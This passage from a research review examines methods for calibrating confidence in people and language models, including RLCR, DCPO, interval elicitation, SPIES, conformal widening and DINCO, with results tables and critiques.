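Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and a group contains two forecasts, 70% and 90%, each rewarded with the negative of its Brier penalty. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.09 and −0.01, so the 90% forecast scores 0.08 higher. If it doesn't, they are −0.49 and −0.81, so the 70% forecast scores 0.32 higher. On average, the accurate 70% forecast scores higher by 0.3 × 0.32 − 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.04.

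Dividing by the standard deviation turns both gaps into 2. The 90% forecast then scores 2 higher 70% of the time and 2 lower the other 30%, so training favours it. The division has removed the difference between what an overconfident forecast loses when it is wrong and the smaller amount it gains when it is right.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) tested this on synthetic data with random outcomes. Ordinary GRPO reached an accuracy of 75.1% and an ECE of 0.239, close to the 0.249 of a model that is always certain. Without the division by the group's standard deviation, accuracy was the same, ECE fell to 0.002 and AUROC rose from 0.750 to 0.823. PPO and another algorithm that doesn't use this division gave similarly good results.

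In that experiment, a single outcome determines the reward for every forecast in the group. In question answering, a group may contain both right and wrong answers, so the bias may be weaker. Damani and colleagues left out the division, as did Tan, Lin and colleagues, which removes one possible source of overconfidence from their results.

### Does accurate confidence cost accuracy?

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than a point on the subjects Damani and colleagues used for training. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report a larger drop and offer an explanation. When a model is overconfident, training can lower its average confidence by making its most confident responses less likely. If those responses are also right more often than the rest, accuracy falls too. The goals of accuracy and calibration then push the model's weights in opposite directions.

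This is consistent with Damani and colleagues' proof, which shows that there is no trade-off for the best possible model. There may still be one during training, before a model reaches that optimum.

Ma and colleagues developed decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), which rewards correctness and calibration separately. The correctness reward trains only the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward trains only the tokens of the confidence score. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on five problem sets, including competition problems.

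| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, answer probability | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

RLCR's accuracy was less than a point below GRPO's when both models stated their confidence. It was about 4 points below the GRPO figure in the first row, but GRPO itself was 3 points less accurate when it also stated its confidence. DCPO's advantage over RLCR is clearer because both state their confidence. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258. On one set of programming problems, accuracy was 32.0% with GRPO, 26.7% with RLCR and 31.4% with DCPO.

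DCPO's confidence reward is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target combines the response's own correctness with the share of right answers in its group of eight. Using only the response's own correctness would encourage stated confidence of 0 or 100%. Using only the group's accuracy would encourage confidence that matches the model's success rate on that question, but would give right and wrong answers to the same question the same target.

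The mixture is a compromise and isn't a proper scoring rule. With equal weights and a group accuracy of 70%, the targets are 85% for right answers and 35% for wrong ones. A model that can't tell which of its answers are right does best by always stating 85%. The reward therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration, and the evidence for DCPO is experimental. On the five mathematics sets, the mixture had an ECE of 0.128, compared with 0.209 for group accuracy alone and 0.138 for individual correctness alone.

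Another way to protect accuracy is to keep the answer fixed. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) gives the model a question and an answer it has already produced, and trains only the confidence score that follows. The model can't earn a higher reward by changing its answer, so a log score with limits on extreme values is safe to use.

Damani and colleagues tried a similar approach with a Brier reward, starting from their RLVR model. When the reward applied to the whole response, accuracy fell to zero, because an empty answer with zero confidence gets a perfect score. When it applied only to the analysis and confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. Damani and colleagues suggest that learning to answer and to estimate confidence together may help, or that an RLVR model may be a poor starting point.

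*RL-ARC* (2026) extends RLCR by using the confidence that the model states during its reasoning as well as the confidence it states for its answer.

### Rewarding calibrated answer probabilities

The methods above train what a model states, but reinforcement learning can also train its answer probabilities if the reward includes them. *Narrow Decision Models* describes an open-source method that samples an answer a with probability p_a and gives it a reward of y_a − p_a, where y_a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong.

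Suppose a model gives one answer 90% and that answer is right 60% of the time. Its average reward is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, so training lowers its probability. The average reward reaches zero at 60%. The expected update is

$$\sum_a p_a\,(y_a - p_a)\,\nabla \ln p_a = \sum_a (y_a - p_a)\,\nabla p_a = -\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla\sum_a (y_a - p_a)^2$$

This step reduces the Brier penalty over all the options. If the right answer is known, however, a developer can minimise the penalty directly, without the noise that sampling adds. Reinforcement learning is more useful when the developer learns only whether the chosen option was right, or when the model has to reason before answering.

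Reasoning creates a further difficulty, because it can leave a model almost certain of its choice in nearly every sample, and rewarding the best-calibrated samples then can't help. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, using three Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before choosing among fixed options. They sampled 64 responses per question before any further training, and between 95% and almost 100% of responses gave the chosen option a probability above 0.99.

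Yaldiz and colleagues then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that had led to a different option. The model switched to that option in 92–100% of cases and still gave it a probability close to 1. The reasoning has already determined the answer by the time the model writes it, so the answer's probability mostly measures how clearly the reasoning points to an option. Sampling the whole response repeatedly might still reveal uncertainty, but the study didn't measure confidence that way.

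Their remedy excludes the answer token from the GRPO update and gives it a separate loss. The target is 100% for the chosen option if the answer is right, and an equal probability for every option if it is wrong. The table averages the results over the three models and four question sets, two of which were not used in training.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 0.182 |
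| SFT on the answer alone | 83.2% | 0.063 |
| GRPO | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| GRPO with separate loss | 86.3% | 0.085 |

Mean confidence stayed at about 98–99% under GRPO, so ECE fell only because accuracy rose. SFT had the lowest error, but the SFT models answered immediately while the GRPO models reasoned first. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of SFT's loss from the effect of skipping the reasoning.

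The separate loss is biased toward overconfidence. If an answer is right with probability a and there are K options, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of a + (1 − a)/K. With two options and a 60% chance of being right, the loss is lowest at 80%. In two of the question sets, the model had to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, so the loss itself may cause some of the remaining overconfidence there.

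### Ranking answers without calibrated probabilities

Overconfidence after reinforcement learning doesn't always mean that a model's probabilities are uninformative. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) compared SFT, RLVR and on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own responses and a stronger model supplies target probabilities for each token. They trained all three versions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems. They measured confidence by how sharply the model's probabilities favoured a few tokens. This measure isn't a probability of being right, so they reported how well it ranks answers, not how well calibrated it is.

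The model's confidence before any reasoning predicted whether it would solve a problem with an average AUROC of 0.644 after distillation, 0.526 after SFT and 0.320 after RLVR. The last figure is worse than chance, so the RLVR model tended to be more confident on problems it would fail.

The methods ranked differently once the reasoning was complete. Keeping only the 10% of responses with the highest confidence before taking a majority vote raised the RLVR model's average accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. The same filter lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4% after SFT and from 58.5% to 53.5% after distillation. SFT was most useful during the reasoning, when stopping low-confidence responses early raised accuracy on one competition set from 19% to 27% using 30% of the tokens.

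Two of the benchmarks are competitions with only 30 problems each, so the smaller differences are unreliable, but the reversal is large enough to matter. SFT may be better for calibrating an immediate answer, as Yaldiz and colleagues found, but not for choosing among completed chains of reasoning.

### Preference data has no answer key

RLCR and the methods that followed it need a check that marks each answer right or wrong. Preference data records only which response a rater liked more. If RLCR's reward used "preferred" in place of "right", the model would learn to predict preferences. Suppose two responses are both right, and 70% of raters choose the first because it is clearer. The reward would be highest if the model stated 70% confidence in the first and 30% in the second, although both deserve 100%.

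PPO-M and CDPO both train high confidence on every chosen response, even a wrong one that beat something worse. PPO-C compares each response with an average over many prompts, so a well-written wrong answer can get a higher reward by claiming certainty. Raters' choices must still carry some information about correctness, since CDPO made confidence better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on questions with known answers. The PPO versions are weaker evidence of this because they mostly lowered confidence overall.

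Developers could instead train confidence on questions with checkable answers and hope that the training carries over to everything else. The result for Olmo 2 is the most encouraging, because its instruct version had been through DPO. On the six new question sets, its ECE fell from 0.48 before further training to 0.20 after RLCR. But all six sets have short, checkable answers, and Damani and colleagues didn't test whether the model remained as good in conversation. They also didn't test whether the improvement would survive preference fine-tuning after RLCR.

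Most conversations contain many claims, and a single confidence score can't describe a response that is partly right. Tan, Lin and colleagues cite work by Zhang and others that attaches a confidence score to each sentence and rewards the score according to whether the sentence is judged factually correct. These judgments provide correctness labels for open-ended text, but any mistakes in them become part of the training. If a judge wrongly marks 10% of true sentences as false and 10% of false ones as true, a sentence with a 90% chance of being true will be marked true 82% of the time, and a proper scoring rule would teach the model to state 82% confidence instead of 90%.

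## Does asking for intervals help people and models?

Answers to most of the questions so far are either right or wrong. A single figure for a quantity, such as next month's temperature, will almost always be slightly off, so people often express their uncertainty as a range. Psychologists typically ask for a range that a person is 90% sure contains the true value. About 90% of these ranges should contain it, but only about 50% usually do, according to *Overconfidence in interval estimates* by McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv. Expertise didn't raise that percentage in their first experiment, where IT professionals and students answered questions about the IT industry and the students' university. Experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out.

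### Coverage and the interval score

Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the true value. If someone gives 100 ranges at 90% confidence and 62 of them contain the truth, coverage is 62%, which is 28 points too low.

Coverage alone is easy to game. A person could give an absurdly wide range nine times out of ten and an impossible one the tenth time, and reach exactly 90% without telling anyone anything. The interval score, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, therefore also penalises width. For a range from l to u that should contain the true value y with probability 1 − α, the score is

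$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

Lower scores are better. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so every unit by which the truth falls outside the range adds 20 to the score. If the truth is 230, the range 100 to 200 scores 100 + 20 × 30 = 700, while the range 50 to 250 scores 200, which is its width. If the truth is 150, the narrower range has the better score, 100 compared with 200.

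The interval score is a proper scoring rule. Raising the upper end of a 90% range by one unit adds 1 to the penalty for width, but takes 20 off the penalty for missing whenever the truth lies above the range. This lowers the expected penalty as long as the truth has more than a 5% chance of lying above the range. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so a forecaster does best by reporting a range that she believes the truth has a 5% chance of falling below and a 5% chance of falling above.

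### Three ways of asking people

Soll and Klayman (2004), in a paper also called *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked people to estimate numbers such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. In one format, people gave an 80% range in a single step. In the other, they separately gave a low figure they were 90% sure the truth exceeded and a high figure they were 90% sure it fell below, which together also make an 80% range. Single-step ranges contained the truth 39% of the time, and ranges made from separate bounds did so 57% of the time. Separate bounds may help because people search their knowledge twice.

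*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested a four-step procedure. Experts gave a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, then stated how confident they were that the range contained the truth. In the usual three-point procedure, the researcher sets the confidence level in advance.

The three studies had 21, 24 and 34 participants, who predicted rates of infectious disease or populations of marine invertebrates. Overall, their 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues call this a substantial improvement on earlier research, but that research used different experts and questions. In the two studies that compared the procedures directly, the four-step procedure did better by 0.61 standard deviations. The 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit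 could be large or almost zero.

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, asked people about every possible value. Their method, Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES), divides the whole scale into bins and has each person assign the bins probabilities that total 100%. The researchers then build a 90% range by starting with the most probable bin and adding neighbours until the total reaches 90%. If someone gives 40% to 60–69°F, 30% to 50–59°F, 20% to 70–79°F and 10% to 40–49°F, their 90% range is 50–79°F.

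The table shows coverage in their three experiments.

| Quantity | Participants | Ordinary 90% range | 90% range from SPIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington, DC, a month ahead | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

The first two rows rest on very few outcomes, because everyone forecast the same city's temperature at around the same time. One cold spell would make most people's ranges miss, which may be why ordinary ranges did so much worse in Washington. The third experiment is better evidence, since each person estimated 16 years. Its SPIES ranges averaged 36 years, twice the width of ordinary ones. The midpoints of SPIES ranges were no closer to the truth than those of ordinary ranges in any of the experiments, so the extra hits came from the ranges being wider.

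In the Pittsburgh experiment, people also gave separate low and high bounds. These did no better than single-step ranges (74% for both methods), so the improvement Soll and Klayman found isn't guaranteed.

### Better calibration or better elicitation?

People may give wider ranges because they have become less sure, or only because of the form they fill in. Haran and colleagues argue that people do become less sure. People who had already used SPIES gave ordinary ranges averaging 20.8 years, compared with 15.6 years for people who hadn't used it yet. But those 20.8-year ranges were still much narrower than the SPIES ranges, which contained the truth only 77% of the time.

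Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the apparent reduction in overconfidence came from the design of the form. Someone given ten bins may feel obliged to put a little probability in most of them, including bins she thinks impossible. Haran and colleagues' Washington experiment is consistent with this. People with about twenty bins gave some probability to 6.4 of them on average, people with about ten gave it to 4.2, and the width of the final range depended on the form's design.

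Hu and Simmons therefore measured everyone's confidence in the same way. Participants made a prediction, some of them filled in a belief distribution like the one in SPIES, and then all of them said how likely their prediction was to be close to the truth. In one study, American football fans predicting a team's score gave themselves a 60.5% chance of being within five points, but were that close 37.7% of the time. Filling in a distribution raised their stated chance by about 4 percentage points compared with doing nothing. In a study of 1,816 people predicting survey answers, confidence rose by a similar amount whether they filled in the distribution before or after predicting.

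In ten preregistered studies, the exercise usually raised confidence and sometimes had no effect. It still produced wider 90% ranges in most of the studies that compared widths. Hu and Simmons also failed to reproduce the effect of SPIES on later ordinary ranges.

SPIES is therefore a better way to elicit a range, which can help anyone who needs one for a decision, but the evidence suggests that it doesn't make people themselves better calibrated. The results for separate bounds and the four-step procedure don't show that people became better calibrated either, because they compare ranges that people gave in different formats.

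### How often do models' ranges contain the truth?

A user can ask a language model for a range in the same way. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs are Overconfident* with FermiEval, a set of rough estimation problems from a school science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). Models answered with a lower and an upper power of ten.

The main tests used small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Their 99% ranges contained the truth about 65% of the time on average. Changing the requested confidence level made almost no difference. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the truth 63% of the time at a requested level of 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

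Epstein and colleagues suggest that each time a model answers, it uses only a random part of the distribution it could infer from its knowledge. If that distribution is accurate and the part contains 65% of the probability, a 99% range would contain the true answer about 64% of the time (0.99 × 65%), and a 90% range about 59% of the time. These figures roughly match the results, but a model that ignored the confidence level in the prompt would also roughly match them.

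More capable models adjust their ranges to the confidence level requested, but not enough. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave 11 models 1,000 forecasting questions drawn from the news, along with a tool for searching older articles. Coverage of 90% ranges went from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the prompt for GPT-5.4 didn't name a confidence level, coverage fell from 75% to 68%. Three models asked for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges gave wider ranges at higher levels, but their coverage fell further below the level requested. Most models' coverage was also lower for large quantities, exceeding 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10 but falling below 65% when it was over 100,000.

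Newer models in the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google families generally had better coverage than their predecessors, so later releases may improve further. More reasoning also improved coverage for some models. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort, while GPT-5.1's stayed between 76% and 78%.

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found far lower coverage. They asked 11 models for statistics about health, personality and jobs, and the 95% ranges contained the truth only 9–44% of the time. More reasoning had no consistent effect. The wording may explain part of the shortfall, because at least some prompts asked for a "95% confidence interval", which in statistics usually describes sampling error. If 20% of 500 people in a survey have a trait, that interval runs from about 16.5% to 23.5%, however unsure the model is about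 the 20%. Some models may have reported this kind of margin instead of their own uncertainty.

People tend to be less overconfident when they judge a range someone else has set than when they set their own. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked models to judge ranges set for them. Each model guessed the age at which an American of a given sex and current age would die, then stated the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age at death. US life tables supplied the true probability.

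Five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for six chat models. Models were most overconfident when the range was narrowest, stating 34.2% on average when the true probability was 9.6%. Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence rose almost point for point with difficulty, so its stated confidence must have hardly changed between easy and hard questions. It ignored the width of the range much as GPT-4o-mini ignored the requested level. The study didn't ask the models to produce ranges for the same questions, so it can't show which task they do better.

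### Asking for a whole distribution

The closest counterpart of SPIES is to ask a model for a full probability distribution. *OpenEstimate* (Marzoev et al., 2025) did this through several protocols. According to Hobor and colleagues' summary, the distributions from six leading models were often inaccurate and overconfident, and changing the protocol helped only modestly. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested a related method, asking models to attach weights to several estimates of a probability. Three measures of error rose by 2 to 4 points, though none of them measured coverage.

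Researchers can also get the distribution from the model's answer probabilities instead of asking for an interval. Epstein and colleagues added up GPT-4o-mini's probabilities for powers of ten, starting with the highest, until the total reached the target. Haran and colleagues did much the same with the probabilities people assigned to bins.

| Level | Coverage, written range | Coverage, answer probabilities | Interval score, written range | Interval score, answer probabilities |
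|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

Coverage rose at every level, so the model's answer probabilities reflected more uncertainty than the ranges it wrote. But the interval score got worse at 90%, because the extra width hurt the score more than the additional hits helped it. The comparison covers only one model because the other two companies' services didn't provide enough probabilities.

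Another way to get a range is to sample a model's answer repeatedly and measure the spread. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) shows that a probe can predict this spread from the model's hidden states without drawing the samples. The probe's 90% ranges contained close to 90% of the model's own samples, but this result doesn't show how often they would contain the true value. Training can make the spread match the model's actual errors more closely. In *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026), rewarding the model for the whole distribution of its sampled answers improved the coverage of 90% ranges.

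### Conformal widening

Conformal prediction corrects ranges after the model has produced them, as post-hoc recalibration does for single probabilities. Epstein and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. Collect n questions with known answers and ask the model for a range on each.
2. For each range, measure how far the truth lies beyond the nearer end, counting the distance as negative if the truth is inside.
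3. Sort these distances and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. Move both ends of every new range outward by that distance.

With 99 questions and a 90% target, the distance chosen is the 90th smallest. If that is 2 powers of ten, a new range of 10³ to 10⁵ widens to 10¹ to 10⁷. The distance for a new question from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has at least a 90% chance of being within the distance chosen, however badly calibrated the original ranges are.

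On FermiEval, the correction brought coverage close to the target for all three models. It also lowered the average interval score from 29.3 to 21.9 for 90% ranges and from 293 to 119 for 99% ranges, so the better coverage more than offset the penalty for wider ranges.

Hobor and colleagues multiplied the widths of the model's ranges, because adding the same distance to every range makes little sense when some answers are percentages and others are salaries. They divided each error by the width of the model's range and used these ratios to find a multiplier for new ranges. If the multiplier is 2 and the estimate is 30, a range of 28 to 32 becomes 30 ± 8, and a range of 25 to 35 becomes 30 ± 20. Coverage came close to 95% for most combinations of model, effort and dataset.

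The guarantee applies only to the average over all questions. A set of ranges can reach 90% overall by covering 99% of the easy questions and 81% of an equal number of hard ones. A single correction could easily have this result, given how much coverage in QuantSightBench varied with the size of the answer. The guarantee also no longer holds when new questions come from a different source.

### Does preference fine-tuning narrow the ranges?

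None of these interval tests compares a base model with its preference-tuned version. The nearest evidence comes from *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023), in which models continued series of numbers. The chat versions of LLaMA-2 typically forecast less accurately than the base versions, but this result concerns forecasting error, not coverage. GPT-4 was much worse calibrated than GPT-3 on random data, but the two models differ in far more than RLHF, and Gruver and colleagues also blame the way GPT-4 processes numbers.

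Base models might write ranges that are just as narrow. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that base models' stated percentages were far off even when their answer probabilities were nearly calibrated, and a range is also something the model states. A version of interval elicitation works for models, and conformal widening can correct the resulting ranges, but nobody has shown that either method restores calibration lost in preference fine-tuning.

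## Does considering the opposite help people and models?

SPIES and similar methods change how people report their uncertainty. Psychologists have also tried to change what people think about beforehand, by asking them to look for reasons they might be wrong.

### Reasons for and against an answer

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, gave volunteers general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers answered ten questions and stated their confidence in each answer, from 50% to 100%. For another ten, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each option and rated the strength of each reason, spending about three minutes on each question.

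In a second experiment, people chose an answer and then wrote just one or two reasons before stating their confidence. Each cell below compares ordinary questions with questions that required reasons.

| Reasons required | People | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Squared calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, for and against both options | 68 | 62.9% → 66.9% | 72.0% → 69.7% | 0.022 → 0.005 |
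| One supporting the chosen answer | 66 | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One contradicting it | 55 | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 68 | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Listing all the reasons cut overconfidence from 9.1 points to 2.8 without feedback. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training had achieved about the same. Accuracy rose by 4.0 points and confidence fell by 2.3, so most of the change came from better answers, although the rise in accuracy could be due to chance. The resolution term of the Brier score, which reflects discrimination, doubled from 0.009 to 0.018, but that could also be due to chance.

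Writing a supporting reason made no difference, presumably because people think of supporting reasons anyway. Writing a contradicting reason significantly reduced calibration error. Overconfidence also fell by about 2 points, but this drop was not significant. Many people found writing contradicting reasons hard, and Koriat and colleagues had to exclude 11 participants from this group because they wrote only or mostly supporting ones.

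Koriat and colleagues had expected that writing one supporting and one contradicting reason would help too, but it had no significant effect. They noticed that the contradicting reasons in this group often only qualified the supporting ones. But calibration error fell by 0.006 both in this group and in the group that wrote only a contradicting reason, so the data don't show that a contradicting reason works better without a supporting one. Another 44 people wrote a reason for each option before choosing, and their calibration did not improve.

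### Why might contrary reasons help?

Koriat and colleagues propose that people favour their own answer in two ways. When they search their memory, they look more for reasons in favour of an option than for reasons against one. In the first experiment, the average participant wrote 18.3 reasons for the options and 13.4 against. After choosing an answer, people base their confidence on the evidence that supports it. The correlation between confidence and the strength of the first reason listed was 0.66 for reasons in favour of the chosen answer and 0.39 for reasons against the rejected one. It was about zero for reasons against the chosen answer and for reasons in favour of the rejected one. Much of the research on overconfidence has adopted a similar explanation, according to *Known Unknowns* (2015).

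Writing contradicting reasons helped even though the strength of those reasons had no bearing on confidence. Koriat and colleagues suggest that the exercise makes people less confident in general, but that they still use supporting reasons to decide which answers deserve more confidence. If so, the method improves calibration much as subtracting a few points from the confidence in every answer would, and it needn't improve discrimination.

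*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) applied the idea to bias instead of calibration. One experiment examined people's tendency to accept new evidence on social issues more readily when it fits their opinions, and the other examined how people test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, getting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The general appeal to be fair may have done less because it gives people nothing specific to think about.

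Considering any plausible alternative, not only the exact opposite, may reduce bias. Hirt and Markman (1995) proposed this in *Multiple Explanation*, reasoning that explaining one alternative leads people to imagine others. This matters for questions with many possible answers, which have no single opposite.

The technique doesn't always work. Writing down reasons why they might not achieve their goals in a case did not make lawyers better calibrated. In a preregistered experiment published in 2023, considering the opposite did not significantly reduce people's bias in evaluating evidence.

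### Can too many reasons backfire?

Someone who struggles to think of objections may conclude that there aren't many. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker tested this in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), using an account of a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They told some students which side had won and asked them to list either two or ten ways the other side could have won. The students then estimated how likely they would have considered the actual result if they hadn't known it.

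The experiment with the fuller set of controls had 79 students. Those who didn't know the result gave the side they were asked about a 48% chance on average. Students who knew the result but listed no thoughts averaged 58%, showing the usual hindsight bias. Those asked for two thoughts averaged 54%, and those asked for ten averaged 68%. The last group listed almost nine thoughts each but rated the task as difficult.

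These numbers may be unreliable. Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* reports eight retractions for Sanna after questions about the data, though it does not name the 2002 paper among them. Replication Index's *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021) examined nine effects from Sanna's unretracted papers, including this one, and found no credible replications. All nine effects exceeded one standard deviation, far more than is typical of similar research. Schwarz replied that the pattern fits many other studies and that he had no reason to expect it to fail. Even if the effect is real, these experiments are a poor guide to its size, and they measured hindsight bias, not calibration.

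### Asking a model for objections or more answers

For a language model, the closest counterpart to considering the opposite is a prompt to explain what might be wrong with its answer. When Damani and colleagues tried this on their RLVR model, its ECE hardly fell.

Tian and colleagues asked models for rival answers instead. They took the idea from psychology, citing Lord and colleagues as well as Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000). The 2000 study found that experts were less influenced by a suggested figure after listing arguments against it. Each model gave one, two or four guesses in a single response, with a probability for each, and the guess it rated most probable counted as its answer. The table shows ECE averaged over the five models.

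| Question set | One guess | Two guesses | Four guesses | Sampled confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.057 | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.106 |
| SciQ | 0.220 | 0.153 | 0.085 | 0.228 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.382 | 0.365 | 0.256 | 0.428 |

Tian and colleagues report that ECE was often about 50% lower for stated confidence than for sampled confidence. In a separate comparison, asking for four guesses instead of one lowered ECE by 61% on SciQ and 33% on TruthfulQA. It didn't help on TriviaQA, where the models were already well calibrated.

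The extra guesses seem mainly to have lowered confidence. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate each model was when it answered only the questions it was most confident about, averaged over every possible cut-off. With four guesses, this measure fell from 0.735 to 0.721 on SciQ and from 0.531 to 0.478 on TruthfulQA, so there is no sign that the extra guesses helped separate right answers from wrong ones. On SciQ, fitting a temperature to the probabilities from a single guess reduced ECE to 0.076, slightly lower than with four guesses and no fitted temperature, but the fitting requires labelled questions.

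The benefit may not extend to newer models. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, asked four models with 32 billion parameters for four guesses each on two sets of factual questions. ECE was higher than with their usual prompt in all eight cases, by 0.01 to 0.07. The usual prompt already asked the models to reason step by step and assess their confidence, which may have left less room for improvement.

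### Comparing an answer with its rivals

A model that lists several guesses in one response can use arithmetic to make their probabilities add up to 100%. This hides any inconsistency in how it would judge each guess alone. To avoid this, *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) introduces distractor-normalized coherence (DINCO), a method that queries the model about each answer separately.

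Suppose a model is asked separately whether an actor was born in 1980, 1985 or 1990, and has 90% confidence in each year. At most one can be right, yet the total is 270%. Dividing each confidence by the total gives 0.9 / 2.7 = 33%. If the model had given 1985 and 1990 only 6% and 4%, the total would be 100% and 1980 would keep its 90%.

In general, if f(a) is the model's confidence in its answer a, and f(d) is its confidence in a rival d, the corrected confidence is

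$$\frac{f(a)}{\max\left(1,\; f(a) + \sum_d w_d\, f(d)\right)}$$

The maximum keeps the correction from raising confidence when the total is below 100%. The weight w_d prevents double counting. A small separate model judges whether one claim implies or contradicts another, and w_d is lower for a rival that repeats another rival or is compatible with the answer. For example, "1990" and "the year 1990" would each get about half the weight of a distinct rival.

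DINCO then averages the result with the share of sampled answers that match the answer being scored. If three of five samples give 1980, the final confidence is (33% + 60%) / 2 ≈ 47%.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute the excess confidence to suggestibility, a tendency to accept whatever claim is in the prompt when the model knows little about the subject. To test this, they had Qwen3-8B judge ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. Its total confidence in the candidates was typically higher on questions it had answered wrongly. Dividing its confidence in an answer by this total should therefore lower confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones, which would improve discrimination as well as calibration.

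The results support this. The first four models in the table answered TriviaQA questions, and the last two answered SimpleQA questions. Confidence before correction is the probability a model assigns to "Yes", relative to "No", when asked whether an answer is correct.

| Model | ECE: uncorrected → divided by total → DINCO | AUROC: uncorrected → divided by total → DINCO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 → 0.171 → 0.097 | 0.817 → 0.853 → 0.879 |
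| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 → 0.084 → 0.177 | 0.720 → 0.806 → 0.835 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.189 → 0.168 → 0.044 | 0.826 → 0.845 → 0.864 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.300 → 0.218 → 0.121 | 0.702 → 0.791 → 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 → 0.164 → 0.089 | 0.644 → 0.729 → 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 → 0.105 → 0.088 | 0.617 → 0.662 → 0.762 |

Dividing by the total raised AUROC for all six models, even before the averaging step, so the rivals must have supplied information about which answers were right. The method also worked on individual claims in biographies, where Qwen3-8B's ECE fell from 0.433 to 0.191 after division and to 0.076 with DINCO.

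The weights are essential, because dividing by the total without them gave Qwen3-8B an ECE of 0.358 on TriviaQA, worse than no correction. DINCO also depends on access to token probabilities. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin used only generated text, its AUROC was 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.697 for Gemini, compared with about 0.75 for sampled confidence from ten responses.

Comparing an answer with alternatives also can't expose a firm misconception. If a model assigns 90% to a wrong answer and close to zero to every alternative, the total stays below 100% and the wrong answer stays at 90%.

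Suggestibility is a reason to be cautious about showing a model objections. A model that readily accepts claims about unfamiliar subjects might accept a bad objection as easily as a good one, which would lower its confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones. Wang and Stengel-Eskin's test used rival answers without arguments for them, so it doesn't measure how often this would happen.

### Do reasoning models consider the opposite unprompted?

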